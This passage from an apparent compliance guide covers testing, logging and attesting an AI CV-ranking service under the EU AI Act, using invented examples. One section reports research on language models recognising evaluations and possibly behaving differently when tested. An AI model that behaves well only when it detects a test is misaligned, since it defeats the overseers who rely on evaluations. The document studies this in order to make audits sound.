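A new model version is the most obvious reason to test again. The Princeton researchers found that accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, but reliability improved only slightly. A newer model behind the CV ranker could therefore pick better applicants on average and still treat similar CVs less consistently.

Results can also expire without any change to the system, because the applicants change. If most applicants started to write their CVs with the same few chatbots, their scores could bunch together. If the scores of 200 applicants spread over 10 points instead of 40, the 0.6-point gap would move an older applicant down 12 places instead of three. T-14 would still give the same result, but the harm would be four times as large.

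Attackers also find new methods, so a result of 0 out of 300 from August does not cover an attack that someone invented in October. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), a bulletin of 9 November, announced a draft catalogue of attacks with a new index for those aimed at AI agents. The CV ranker isn't an agent, but its vendor can check such catalogues for attacks that would also work in a CV.

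A test set loses its value if its contents leak into a model's training data, because the model may then do well on the test CVs without handling new ones any better. Keeping the set private helps, but the vendor has to send its test CVs to the model's supplier to run the tests, so its contract should forbid the supplier from training on them. In July 2026, NIST started a programme that tests models on unpublished data. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, the programme will initially cover models that process images as well as text. It therefore offers a CV-ranking vendor little help for now.

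### When a model recognises the test

If a model can tell that someone is testing it, its behavior may change and distort the results. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that the model may behave well because of the test, or badly because it detects that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

Many models do seem to distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of six models as they processed both kinds of prompt. The classifier's AUROC was above 0.7 for every model, meaning that, given a random test prompt and a random ordinary one, it would pick out the test prompt more than 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

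A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave differently because of it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they mention that they are in a test. But it also reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of one model's alignment (roughly, whether its behaviour matches what its developers intend) because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. Researchers therefore disagree about how much test recognition distorts results, and the effect may differ between models.

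The CV-ranking model gets few clues that it is being tested, because each request contains one CV and the usual prompt, so the two CVs in a pair never appear together. However, invented CVs are often tidier than real ones, and a model trained to avoid discrimination might be especially careful with a CV that resembles a well-known bias test. The vendor can copy the layouts and spelling mistakes of real CVs and send the test CVs through the same software as real applications. The employer can also check whether applicants with early graduation years score lower in live use than others with similar qualifications. This comparison is less precise than T-14, but it uses real applications.

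### Fixed dates and triggers

A calendar rule such as New York's is easy to check, since anyone can compare the date of the audit with today's date. It also catches slow changes that nobody noticed, but a result can become worthless the day after the test. Testing after a trigger, such as a new prompt, means testing when there is a known reason to. But somebody has to notice the event and admit that it matters, and a vendor in a hurry may decide that a change is too small to count.

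Using both covers most of these gaps. The vendor of the CV ranker could write the following rules into its file:

| Event | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model snapshot, prompt or filter | Full battery, before the change goes live |
| Average of the daily check shifts by 1 point | Full battery |
| Employer starts to recruit for a new kind of job | Accuracy and bias, with CVs for that job |
| Someone publishes a new attack that could work in a CV | Prompt injection, with the new attack added |
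| Test set leaks | Affected tests, with new CVs |
| Applicant complains about age bias | T-14, with CVs for the job in question |
| None of these by 1 March 2027 | Full battery |

The best interval between scheduled tests depends on how many decisions the system influences. AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents, calls for tests every quarter, and the employer rejects about 8,500 applicants in that time. If T-14 passed in August and failed in March, the two results would not show when the bias began, and the employer might have to reconsider about 17,000 rejections. If it ran T-14 every month, which needs only 2,400 scores per run, it would have to reconsider about 2,800.

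## Logs: what must be recorded and kept

A log is a record that software writes automatically while an AI system runs. The vendor tested release 2.4 on invented CVs in August, and the release's logs record what it did with real applications from September. If the software doesn't log an event when it happens, nobody can log it later, so the vendor and the employer have to agree on the logging requirements before launch. Their written minimum, called the logging baseline, lists the events and fields to record, how long to keep them, who may read them and how to detect gaps.

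### One decision in the log

The service creates one entry for each application it scores, and later adds the recruiter's actions to it. The entry for application 4417, again with invented details, could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Entry number and type | 6517; live application (not a test) |
| Time of scoring | 12 October 2026, 21:17:09 UTC |
| Version | Release 2.4: Corvid 3 snapshot of 15 June 2026, prompt version 17, filters version 6, text extractor version 5.1 |
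| Input reference | Application 4417, vacancy 212; fingerprints of the CV and the job description |
| Score and reason | 38; "little experience of stock control" |
| Reviewer's action | Recruiter 07 opened the application on 14 October at 10:41 UTC and confirmed the rejection at 10:44 |
| Override | None |
| Error | First request to the language model timed out; second succeeded |

The version field copies the component versions from the identity record. The input reference points to the CV, which is not copied into the log. An override means a recruiter disagreed with the score and moved the applicant up or down the list. All times are in UTC because the vendor's servers in Dublin and the supplier's in Frankfurt are in different time zones. Local times would make the model seem to take an hour to reply.

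The baseline also covers events that don't belong to any one application, such as changes to the prompt, outages, data exports and deletions from the log. For release 2.4, the companies keep decision entries for 24 months, CVs for 12 months and routine technical messages for six. Recruiters can read the entries for their own vacancies, and the vendor's engineers can read all entries but not the CVs. Only someone who doesn't run the service can delete anything.

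### Extra fields for agents

The CV ranker only returns a score and a reason. Suppose a later release could also email applicants about missing certificates and book interviews. It would then be an agent, and one application could lead to dozens of actions. Its log would need further fields:

| Extra field | Example |
|---|---|
| Run and step | Run 8812, step 9 of 14 |
| Tool call | Calendar search, with the dates requested and the result |
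| Permission | May see when recruiters are free, but not what their appointments are |
| Approval | Recruiter 07 approved the invitation at 09:12 after seeing its full text |

The log has to record the permissions in force when the system acted, since an administrator may change them the next day. An approval entry should also show what the approver saw, because a recruiter who clicked "yes" under "Send email?" without seeing the email has approved much less than one who read it.

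Bernstein's *EU AI Act Article 12 evidence pack*, a guide for users of a tool that coordinates AI agents, describes how to export such logs for either a chosen period or a single run. An auditor needs everything from the period to check for missing entries, but needs the export of a single run to investigate one applicant's complaint.

### What the AI Act requires

*Article 12*, in the European Commission's text, requires high-risk systems to allow automatic logging throughout their lifetime. The systems must be able to record events relevant to recognising risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after the sale, and to the deployer's monitoring during use.

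The Act sets minimum fields only for remote biometric identification. Those logs must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match and who verified the result. The CV-ranking vendor has to choose its own fields and be able to defend the choice.

Two further articles require providers and deployers to keep logs. Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, covers providers. Article 26(6), in the European Commission's *Article 26*, covers deployers. Both must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. The European Union left all three articles unchanged when it postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027.

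The ranking service runs on the vendor's servers, so the vendor controls most of the service's logs. The employer controls its personnel database and any logs it has exported. The language model's supplier probably has logs of the vendor's requests, but neither article requires the supplier to keep them, because it isn't the provider of the high-risk system. If the vendor wants to rely on those logs in an investigation, it needs a clause in its contract with the supplier that requires them to be kept.

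Companies can easily get the retention period for logs wrong. Bernstein's guide treats the paragraph on biometric identification as the source of a retention rule and lists the period for high-risk systems as ten years. In the Act, the ten-year period applies to technical documentation. An employer that followed the guide would keep applicants' data for 20 times the legal minimum, which data protection law may well forbid.

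### ISO/IEC 24970 and the European standards

ISO/IEC 24970 is a new international standard on logging for AI systems. National standards bodies voted on a draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), until February 2026. It reached the final-draft stage that spring, according to Adam Leon Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026). The German standards body DIN lists the European edition as a final draft too, on its project page *Artificial intelligence*, with publication planned for June 2027. That is less than six months before the Act's rules apply to hiring systems.

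The 2025 draft groups the triggers for a log entry by where they come from:

- operation, such as software errors, unusual inputs and users' requests
- automated monitoring, such as signs of an attack, unwanted bias or drift
- human oversight, such as a person stepping in.

The draft offers a sample data structure in an annex but doesn't prescribe one format. The technical documentation must justify which events the system logs, how accurate its timestamps are and what limits privacy places on the log. It must also specify what happens when logging fails, for example because the storage is full. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German association of electrical engineers, adds that the logs must capture error messages, retries and any fallback the system used. Under the draft, the entry for application 4417 should therefore mention the timeout even though the second request succeeded.

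Two companies could follow the draft and keep very different logs. According to its introduction, developers "cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running". An auditor can check whether the vendor gave good reasons for what it chose to log, but can't simply compare the logs with a list of fields.

A separate European draft, prEN 18229-1, covers logging for the AI Act and refers to ISO/IEC 24970 for technical guidance. Once the EU has cited a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the matching requirements. prEN 18229-1 had only reached public comment in spring 2026, so no logging standard gives the vendor this presumption yet.

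### Finding missing entries

Suppose that in March 2027 an auditor checks the log for the six months from 1 September. The employer's personnel database lists 20,000 decisions, and the auditor finds log entries for 19,940 of them. The log is 99.7 percent complete, and the vendor has to explain the 60 missing entries.

The auditor matches application numbers because comparing totals would be misleading. The vendor's daily check of 50 invented CVs also produces log entries, 9,050 of them in 181 days. These bring the raw total to 28,990, far more than the number of decisions, which would hide the gap in the logs. The auditor can also check the logs against the supplier's invoices, which show the number of requests to the language model.

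The vendor finds that 52 of the missing applications arrived within 40 minutes, just before a popular vacancy closed, when the log's storage was full. The service scored them normally, and the recruiters' screen still has the scores. The other eight are spread over the whole period. The software failed to extract any text from these applicants' CVs, so they never got a score, and the service writes a log entry only after it has produced one. The recruiters' screen put these eight at the bottom of the list.

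The eight cases are only 0.04 percent of the total, but they matter more than the 52. A log that omits failed attempts will show the fewest problems where the system works worst. The vendor should create the entry when an application arrives and add the score afterwards.

Companies should check their logs for gaps before an auditor does. If the software numbers its entries, a jump from 6517 to 6519 shows that one is missing. The software can also write a short "still running" entry every minute, which shows that logging still works when there is no other activity to record. An administrator who can renumber or invent entries can defeat both methods, so the strongest logs also use tamper-evident storage.

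### Reconstructing 25 decisions

A complete log may still contain too little to explain a decision. The auditor therefore picks 25 of the 20,000 decisions at random and asks the companies to reconstruct each one. For application 4417, they have to produce the CV, check it against its fingerprint, find prompt version 17 and the job description, and show the score the recruiter saw and what the recruiter did next.

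The auditor may also ask the vendor to run the CV again, but the new score may not be exactly 38. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 2√2, or about 2.8 points. A second score within about 5.5 points of the first would be consistent with it. This check works only while the supplier still offers the June snapshot of Corvid 3.

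Suppose the companies produce all 25 CVs, but the auditor finds two problems. One rejection has no reviewer's action, because someone had closed the vacancy with the bulk command. Also, 16 of the 25 entries list filters version 6, although the vendor's change history shows that version 7 went live on 3 November. The vendor's engineers had forgotten to update the label, so about 13,000 entries list the wrong version. The auditor will also want to see the full test battery that a new filter should have triggered.

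A sample of 25 can easily miss rare mistakes. Even if all 25 reconstructions are perfect, up to 11 percent of all decisions could still have problems.

The exercise also shows whether anyone can retrieve the logs. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, warns that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often can't prove that these cover the AI system in question, or that someone knows how to retrieve its logs. The auditor should note how long the 25 reconstructions took. If they took three weeks, the companies would struggle to meet incident-reporting deadlines.

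Reconstruction cannot show why the model gave a score of 38. The model produced the phrase "little experience of stock control" along with the score, but the real cause may have been something else in the CV.

### When normal behaviour changes

In monitoring, "baseline" also means the normal range of a system's behaviour. Drift is a gradual or sudden move out of that range. The daily check with 50 invented CVs can detect changes in the service, but only the live log can also show changes in the applicants or recruiters.

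Suppose recruiters overrode 4 percent of scores in the first eight weeks. The employer receives about 770 applications a week, so the weekly rate has a standard error of √(0.04 × 0.96/770), or 0.7 percentage points. The companies set the threshold at 6 percent, nearly three standard errors above the 4 percent rate. If the override rate exceeds the threshold in any week, the vendor must run the full test battery within two working days, and a second recruiter must re-read 50 of that week's rejections.

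If overrides were independent, the rate would exceed 6 percent by chance only about once in several years. In practice they cluster, because one badly written job description can skew the results for a whole vacancy, so the companies should expect more false alarms.

The vendor should calculate the normal range once for each release and keep it fixed until the next. If it recalculated the range every week from recent data, a rate that rose by a tenth of a point at a time would always look normal. The vendor should also look into a sharp fall in overrides, which may mean that recruiters have stopped reading the applications.

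### From the log to an incident report

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after the sale. appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* treats checking a log of the system's outputs for drift as one way to do this. The European Commission must publish a template for the provider's monitoring plan by 2 September 2027. An employer that uses such a system for recruiting must monitor it according to the provider's instructions. If the employer has reason to think the system presents a risk even when recruiters follow those instructions, it must tell the provider and the authority and stop using the system.

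Serious incidents also require a formal report. Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* reproduces the definition, which includes deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It also includes breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so a ranking service that discriminates by age could cause a serious incident without physically hurting anybody.

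Under *Article 73*, in the European Commission's text, the provider must report as soon as it has established that the system caused the incident or that this is reasonably likely. The final deadline depends on the incident:

| Incident | Latest report after the company becomes aware |
|---|---|
| Most serious incidents | 15 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Widespread infringement, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |

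An incident record should therefore start with the time someone first noticed the problem. Suppose a recruiter writes on 12 November that "older applicants keep coming out too low", but the employer tells the vendor only on 20 November. The Act counts the 15 days from the deployer's awareness "where applicable", so an authority could argue that they end on 27 November instead of 5 December. The record should also cover the version, the decisions affected, the people the companies told, the cause and the correction, and refer to R-07, the risk register's entry for age bias.

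The vendor may send an incomplete report first and finish it later. However, before it has told the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. Rewriting the prompt the same evening could destroy the evidence. It would be better for the employer to stop using the ranking while the vendor saves a copy of everything and suspends the routine deletion of logs.

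The Commission was supposed to issue guidance on these reports by 2 August 2025. It published a draft with a reporting template eight weeks late (European Commission, *AI Act*, 2025).

### Personal data in the logs

An investigator would like to have every CV exactly as the service received it. A CV contains someone's working life, however, and sometimes details of their health or family. Data protection law limits how much of this the companies may keep and for how long. Three common compromises protect applicants at some cost to the investigator:

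| Compromise | What the log contains | What the investigator loses |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction | The CV's text without names, addresses and dates | Any way to see whether the filter missed a date of birth or whether an old graduation year lowered the score |
| Hash | Only a fingerprint of the CV | The contents; a copy that someone has saved again may not match either |
| Separate stores | A reference to the CV in another database, with stricter access and earlier deletion | Time spent getting a second permission, and the CV itself once the employer has deleted it |

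Hashing protects a long document well, but it is a poor way to protect a short field such as a date of birth. A century has only about 36,500 possible dates, and a computer can hash them all in a moment to find the match.

For the CV-ranking service, separate stores combined with a hash are probably the best choice. For the first 12 months, an investigator with permission can read the CV and confirm that nobody has changed it. After that, the log still contains the score, the version and the recruiter's actions, and an applicant who complains can supply the original file for comparison with the hash. Redaction would be a poor choice because it removes the clues to age bias, which is the risk the vendor most needs to monitor.

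The log also contains personal data about the recruiters. It shows how long recruiter 07 spent on each application, which an auditor needs to judge whether the human review is real. A manager could use the same figures to rank staff by speed, and recruiters who expect that will probably read faster and less carefully. The employer can reduce this risk by withholding the list that links numbers to names from line managers and opening it only for a specific investigation.

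## Attestations: signed statements, auditors' opinions and cryptographic proofs

An attestation can be a company's own declaration, an outside auditor's opinion or a proof that a computer signs. A vendor that advertises its CV ranker as "attested" could mean any of these, so a buyer should ask who made the statement and what it covers.

| Attestation | Who makes it | What it asserts | Who answers for it | What it does not show |
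|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU declaration of conformity | Provider | The system meets the AI Act's high-risk requirements | Provider | That anyone outside the company checked |
| Management's assertion in a SOC 2 report | Management of the examined company | Its controls meet the chosen criteria | The company | That the criteria cover the risk the reader cares about |
| Officer's sign-off | A named person | This person reviewed and approved something | The company, and sometimes the officer | That the officer understood the evidence |
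| Accountant's opinion | Public accountant | The subject matter meets the criteria in all material respects | The accounting firm, for its work | That every control worked every time |
| Certificate | Certification body | A management system meets a standard | The certification body, for its audit | That a particular AI system works well |
| Cryptographic proof | Holder of the signing key | A record has stayed the same since it was signed or timestamped | The key holder, as far as law or contract provides | That the record was true or complete at the start |

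### The EU declaration of conformity

Release 2.4 needs no declaration, because the high-risk rules do not apply to it yet. Suppose the vendor launches a redesigned release 3.0 on 10 January 2028. The European Commission's *Article 47* requires a separate signed declaration for each high-risk system, on paper or in electronic form. Future of Life Institute's *Annex V* lists eight items, which the vendor could fill in like this:

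| Item | Possible entry for release 3.0 |
|---|---|
| 1. Name, type and reference | CV-ranking service, release 3.0, with the fingerprint of its identity record |
| 2. Provider | The vendor's name and address |
| 3. Responsibility | The vendor issues the declaration under its sole responsibility |
| 4. Conformity | The system conforms with the AI Act |
| 5. Personal data | The system complies with the GDPR and two related EU laws |
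| 6. Standards | The harmonised standards that the vendor used |
| 7. Notified body | Not applicable; the vendor assessed the system itself |
| 8. Place, date and signature | Dublin, 7 January 2028; Ines Moreau, managing director, for the vendor |

The fifth item is difficult because the vendor vouches for the system's compliance with data protection law, but the employer decides why and how to process applicants' data. The vendor can reduce this difficulty by recording which settings the employer must use.

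The provider assumes responsibility for the system's compliance by drawing up the declaration. The Act requires the signatory's name and function but sets no minimum seniority, so a sales manager could sign. Ms Moreau's signature is better evidence because she had the power to stop the release. The provider must also keep the declaration up to date. A product that falls under several EU laws needs only one declaration for all of them.

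### Management's assertion and the officer's sign-off

In a SOC 2 examination, management first states in writing that its description of the system is accurate and that its controls meet the criteria. The accountant then tests this assertion. For the CV-ranking vendor, the assertion might cover the security of the service from 1 September 2026 to 28 February 2027. A customer could receive a favourable report even if the service ranked older applicants too low, because the security criteria do not cover age bias.

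A sign-off connects a decision with a person, as Ms Moreau's acceptance of R-07, the risk of age bias, does. Her sign-off would be stronger if it listed what she had read, such as the report on T-14 with its 27 worst pairs. Officers often sign whatever their staff put in front of them, and an auditor can test whether Ms Moreau did so by asking her what a gap of 0.6 points means for an applicant.

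Some laws make the signatory personally liable. Since 2002, the chief executives and finance chiefs of companies listed in the United States have had to certify their financial reports, and anyone who wilfully certifies a false one risks up to 20 years in prison. California likewise requires risk assessments to be certified under penalty of perjury. The AI Act instead fines the provider for a false declaration, even if an employee signed it.

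### How much assurance an accountant gives

Accountants offer two levels of assurance. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed revisions to examination and review engagements in the attestation standards*, an examination aims for reasonable assurance, which is high but not absolute, that the subject matter is free from material misstatement when judged against the criteria. The examiner concludes that the claim is right "in all material respects". A review aims only for limited assurance about whether the subject matter needs any material changes, and the reviewer reports only that nothing came up that would require such a change.

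Suppose the employer claims that its log contains every hiring decision. In a review, the accountant would mostly ask staff how logging works and compare totals that should agree, which could easily fail to reveal the 60 missing entries. In an examination, the accountant would probably find them by matching individual application numbers. SOC 2 reports come from examinations. Accountants also perform agreed-upon procedures, where they carry out specified checks and report the findings without giving an opinion.

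The AICPA's Auditing Standards Board proposed changes to these rules in February and March 2026. None of the subject-specific sections that the Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes* lists is about AI, but the revised general sections would apply to AI examinations. Several of the changes concern evidence:

- An examiner would have to assess whether information is precise and detailed enough, and obtain evidence that it is accurate and complete. A reviewer would not.
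- The standards would stop using the phrase "review evidence", because a review uses the same kind of evidence as an examination but may need less of it.
- Both would have to follow rules on using the work of management's specialists, such as a statistician whom the vendor hired to run T-14.
- An examiner would also have rules for using information that someone else has reported on.
- An examiner would have to look harder for risks of fraud and breaches of law.

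The first change matters most for an evidence file. A vendor that exports a log to a spreadsheet would have to help the examiner confirm that the export is complete. Good examiners already check this, so the change would mainly affect those who are careless. The AICPA expects to adopt the proposals in 2027, and they would apply to engagements beginning on or after 15 June 2029.

### Opinions and certificates

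A certification body issues a certificate if a company's management system meets a standard such as ISO/IEC 42001. The certificate typically lasts three years, with shorter audits in between. An accountant's opinion covers a date or a past period, not what happens afterwards. Along with the accountant's opinion, a SOC 2 report describes the controls, the tests and any failures, while a certificate usually fits on one page. A customer who wants to know whether the vendor reviews access to its logs will learn more from the report.

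The two professions also have different supervisors. American states license public accountants, while national accreditation bodies check that certification bodies are competent and impartial. Accreditation is not always compulsory, so a company can sometimes get a certificate from an unaccredited body. A fabricated report can look much like a real one, so a buyer should look up the firm in the official register.

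### Exposing an edited log

Cryptographic proofs start with a hash, such as the prompt's fingerprint in the identity record. A hash shows whether a file has changed, but someone who can replace the file can also replace its hash.

A chained log makes such a change harder to hide, because each hash also depends on the one before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1) together with event i)

Here H is the hash function and h(i) is the hash of entry i. In a toy version, H multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the applicant's score and keeps the last two digits. Suppose the hash before entry 6516 is 10, and the service then scores three applicants. After a complaint about age bias, someone changes the second score from 38 to 83.

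| Entry | Score | Original hash | Recalculated after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6516 | 71 | 7 × 10 + 71 = 141, so 41 | 41 |
| 6517 | 38, changed to 83 | 7 × 41 + 38 = 325, so 25 | 7 × 41 + 83 = 370, so 70 |
| 6518 | 55 | 7 × 25 + 55 = 230, so 30 | 7 × 70 + 55 = 545, so 45 |

If the culprit changes only the score, the auditor calculates a hash of 70 for entry 6517 but finds 25 in the log. If the culprit also replaces the 25 with 70, entry 6518 no longer matches. The toy function is easy to cheat because scores of 0 and 100 give the same hash. A real hash function, such as SHA-256, uses the whole entry and has 2^256 possible results, so nobody knows a practical way to find two entries with the same hash.

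The vendor owns the log, so it can recalculate the whole chain. The hashes then run 41, 70, 45, and every entry fits, so an auditor who has only the log cannot detect the edit. If the vendor had sent the latest hash to the employer that night, however, the employer would have a 30 where the log now has a 45. This practice, called anchoring, also reveals when someone has cut off the last few entries, which would otherwise leave a shorter but valid chain.

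Anchoring protects only log entries made before the hash is sent. If the vendor sends a hash every midnight, it still has almost three hours to rewrite the entry for application 4417, which the service scored at 21:17 on 12 October. Sending a hash every ten minutes would shorten that window and cost little more.

A digital signature links the log to the vendor. The vendor signs the hash with a private key that only it should hold, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. This stops an outsider from passing off a false log as the vendor's, but the vendor can still rewrite the log and sign the new version. A timestamp from an outside service makes later changes detectable. The service receives only the hash, adds the time and signs both, so no applicant's data leaves the vendor. The timestamp proves that the log existed by that time, but the entries could be older or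 invented.

Chaining also means the companies can no longer add a recruiter's action to an existing entry, so each action needs its own entry. When they delete entries after 24 months, they have to keep the hash of the last deleted entry, or nobody can check the first remaining one.

Bernstein's *Regulator-mapped compliance packs* documents a tool that exports chained and signed logs of AI agents. An auditor can verify an export without installing the main product, and the check fails if even one byte has changed, including in a PDF. The tool lists missing documents as gaps. It also compares the hash of the action a person saw with the hash of the action the agent carried out. This would catch an agent that sent a different email from the one a recruiter approved. The documentation presents the retention export as proof that nobody has truncated or rewritten the log. If the operator holds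 both the log and the signing key, the export can prove this only if someone outside has an earlier hash.

### How long a signature lasts

The vendor must keep the declaration for release 3.0 until 2038, and some current signature methods may not stay secure that long. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms, and they do not consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public. NIST's newer post-quantum standards are unaffected.

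Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency had urged operators of national security systems to switch to post-quantum methods immediately. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from the agency's list of algorithms that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than experts thought. These include Ed25519, which Bernstein uses for its signatures. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less confident, because the agency had already preferred other methods in earlier guidance.

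The vendor can prepare without knowing who is right. If someone works out its private key in 2033, they could sign a false test report and date it 2028. An independent record of the hashes from 2028 would expose the forgery, because it would not include the false report's hash. For new signatures, Valsorda recommends ML-DSA, one of the post-quantum standards. The vendor should also get new timestamps for its old records before the old signature method fails.

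### Signed provenance and signed models

A provenance statement describes how a piece of software was made. The in-toto framework provides a common format for signed statements that identify a file by its hash and make claims about it. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) uses this format to record which source code and build system produced a file. Level 1 requires only that the statement exist. Level 2 requires a hosted build service, rather than the developer, to sign it. Level 3 also requires the service to keep the signing key out of the developer's reach.

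A signed statement for the installed file could have kept the wrong filter version out of the vendor's log if the service had copied the version from it.

Model signing applies the same idea to a model's files. In 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation released a tool that hashes every file of a model and signs the list of hashes. A company that downloads an open model can use the signed list to check that nobody swapped the weights during the download. The CV-ranking vendor rents Corvid 3, so it has no files to check.

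### Proving that a test ran on a particular model

Secure hardware could give the vendor evidence about a model it cannot inspect. A trusted execution environment is a part of a computer that even the computer's operator can't read or alter. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used one to test a model without showing the model to the auditor or the test questions to the model's owner:

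1. The environment starts from published software, and the hardware signs a measurement of that software. Both sides check it before they send anything.
2. The model's owner sends the model in encrypted form, and the auditor sends the test code and questions in the same way.
3. The environment hashes everything it has received and runs the test.
4. The hardware signs a statement that links the hashes to the result, and a public log stores it.

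A user can later receive a similar statement with each answer, showing that the answer came from the tested model. For the CV-ranking service, that statement would link T-14 to the score of 38 for application 4417.

The prototype ran three tests on a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, with 500 prompts each. The costs were high:

| Setup | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second |
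|---|---|---|
| Secure environment on an ordinary processor | $5.80 | 1.84 |
| The same number of processor cores, unprotected | $2.61 | 2.04 |
| Graphics processor (GPU), unprotected | $0.12 | 202 |

The test cost about 48 times as much on the secure machine as on the GPU. The paper's figure of 21.7 times matches the gap between an unprotected processor and the GPU. If each of T-14's 2,400 scores took 1,500 tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes), the test would cost about $209 and take 23 days on one secure machine, compared with $4 and five hours on the GPU.

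Schnabl and colleagues also had to compress the model to fit it into memory. The compressed model answered 51.4 percent of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9 percent for the uncompressed model on the GPU. They can prove that the compressed model came from the original, but this doesn't show that the two models treat older applicants the same way.

GPUs with built-in protection have since removed most of the slowdown. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports a slowdown of under 7 percent for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and near zero for one with 70 billion. Obtaining the signed measurement took about 1.2 seconds in *EnclaveX* (2026). Early versions of this protection covered only one GPU at a time, which ruled out the largest models, but *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes encrypted connections between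 several GPUs.

Access is the larger obstacle for the vendor. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), neither Anthropic nor OpenAI documents a service that runs its models this way, and Google does not offer one for Gemini through its API. A vendor that wanted such proof now would probably have to run an open model on rented secure GPUs.

The proof also depends on the hardware's maker, because every signature is ultimately checked against the maker's key. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on several makers' hardware, so readers can choose which maker to trust. This makes the result more reliable but increases the risk of a leak, since a flaw in any one product could expose the model. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* adds that makers have accepted weaker protection against physical attacks in return for speed. An auditor should therefore prefer a test in a data centre that the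 model's owner can't enter.

### False and missing records

Cryptographic proofs can show that nobody has altered a record since a given time, but not that the record was true or complete when it was made. A chained log would have preserved the wrong filter version too, and it would have passed every check with the eight applicants missing from it. The auditor would still have needed the comparison with the personnel database.

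Secure hardware has the same limit. It can prove that test T-14 ran on a certain model with 400 pairs of CVs, but not that those pairs are a good test of age bias. It also does not show whether the vendor ran the test nine times in private before publishing the tenth result.

Timestamps can help prevent selective reporting if the vendor uses them early enough. If the vendor had timestamped the plan for T-14 on 3 August, it could prove that it set the pass threshold before the first run on 6 August. If it had also registered every run with the employer before starting it, the employer could tell when a result was missing.

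## Putting the file together and keeping it current

An evidence file needs an index that lists each record with its owner, version and dates, so a reader can find a record quickly and see which are missing or overdue. The index for the CV-ranking service could look like this on 1 October 2026, a month after release 2.4 went into use.

In the last column, "Act" refers to articles of the EU AI Act, whose high-risk rules do not apply yet. "ISO" refers to clauses and controls of ISO/IEC 42001, and "CC" to the security criteria for SOC 2. Customers see some records after signing a confidentiality agreement, but only auditors and authorities see those marked "full file".

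| Record | Owner | Version | Date | Next due | Who may see it | Demands it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Identity record and component list | Vendor's head of engineering | 2.4 | 31 Aug 2026 | Next release | Customers, without the prompt | Act 11; ISO A.6.2.7; SOC 2 system description |
| 2. Model supplier's documents and answers | Vendor's managing director | Corvid 3, June snapshot | 31 Aug 2026 | 1 Jul 2027 | Full file | Act 25; ISO A.10.3; CC9.2 |
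| 3. Instructions for employers | Vendor's head of engineering | 2.4 | 24 Aug 2026 | Next release | Customers | Act 13; ISO A.8.2; CC2.3 |
| 4. Risk register | Vendor's managing director | 2.4 | 27 Aug 2026 | 1 Mar 2027 | Full file | Act 9; ISO 8.2; CC3.2 for security risks |
| 5. AI impact assessment | Vendor's managing director | 2.4 | 27 Aug 2026 | 1 Mar 2027 | Full file | ISO 8.4 |
| 6. Data protection impact assessment | Employer's head of recruitment | 2.4, employer's settings | 26 Aug 2026 | 26 Aug 2027 | Full file | GDPR 35; Act 26 |
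| 7. Test battery | Vendor's test engineer | 2.4 | 19 Aug 2026 | 1 Mar 2027 | Customers, as a summary | Act 15; ISO A.6.2.4 |
| 8. Human review test | Employer's head of recruitment | 2.4 | 28 Aug 2026 | 1 Mar 2027 | Full file | Act 14 and 26; ISO A.9.2 |
| 9. Hiring procedure and training list | Employer's head of recruitment | All | 20 Aug 2026 | 20 Aug 2027 | Full file | Act 26; ISO A.9.2 |
| 10. Security test | Vendor's head of engineering | Company-wide | 12 May 2026 | 30 Nov 2026, for the ranking service | Customers, as a summary | None yet for release 2.4 |
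| 11. Decision log | Vendor's head of engineering | 2.4 | Since 1 Sep 2026 | Completeness check, 1 Mar 2027 | Full file | Act 12 and 19; ISO A.6.2.8; CC7.2 |
| 12. Daily check of 50 CVs | Vendor's test engineer | 2.4 | Daily | Daily | Full file | Act 72; ISO A.6.2.6 |
| 13. Change history with approvals | Vendor's head of engineering | All | 1 Sep 2026 | Next change | Full file | Act 11; ISO 8.1; CC8.1 |
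| 14. Access list for logs and prompt | Vendor's head of engineering | 2.4 | 1 Oct 2026 | 1 Jan 2027 | Full file | Act 15; CC6.3 |
| 15. Incidents and complaints | Vendor's managing director | 2.4 | Opened 1 Sep 2026, no entries | 1 Mar 2027 | Full file | Act 73; ISO A.8.4; CC7.4 |
| 16. Attestations | Vendor's managing director | 2.4 | None signed yet | SOC 2 report, April 2027 | Customers | SOC 2 |

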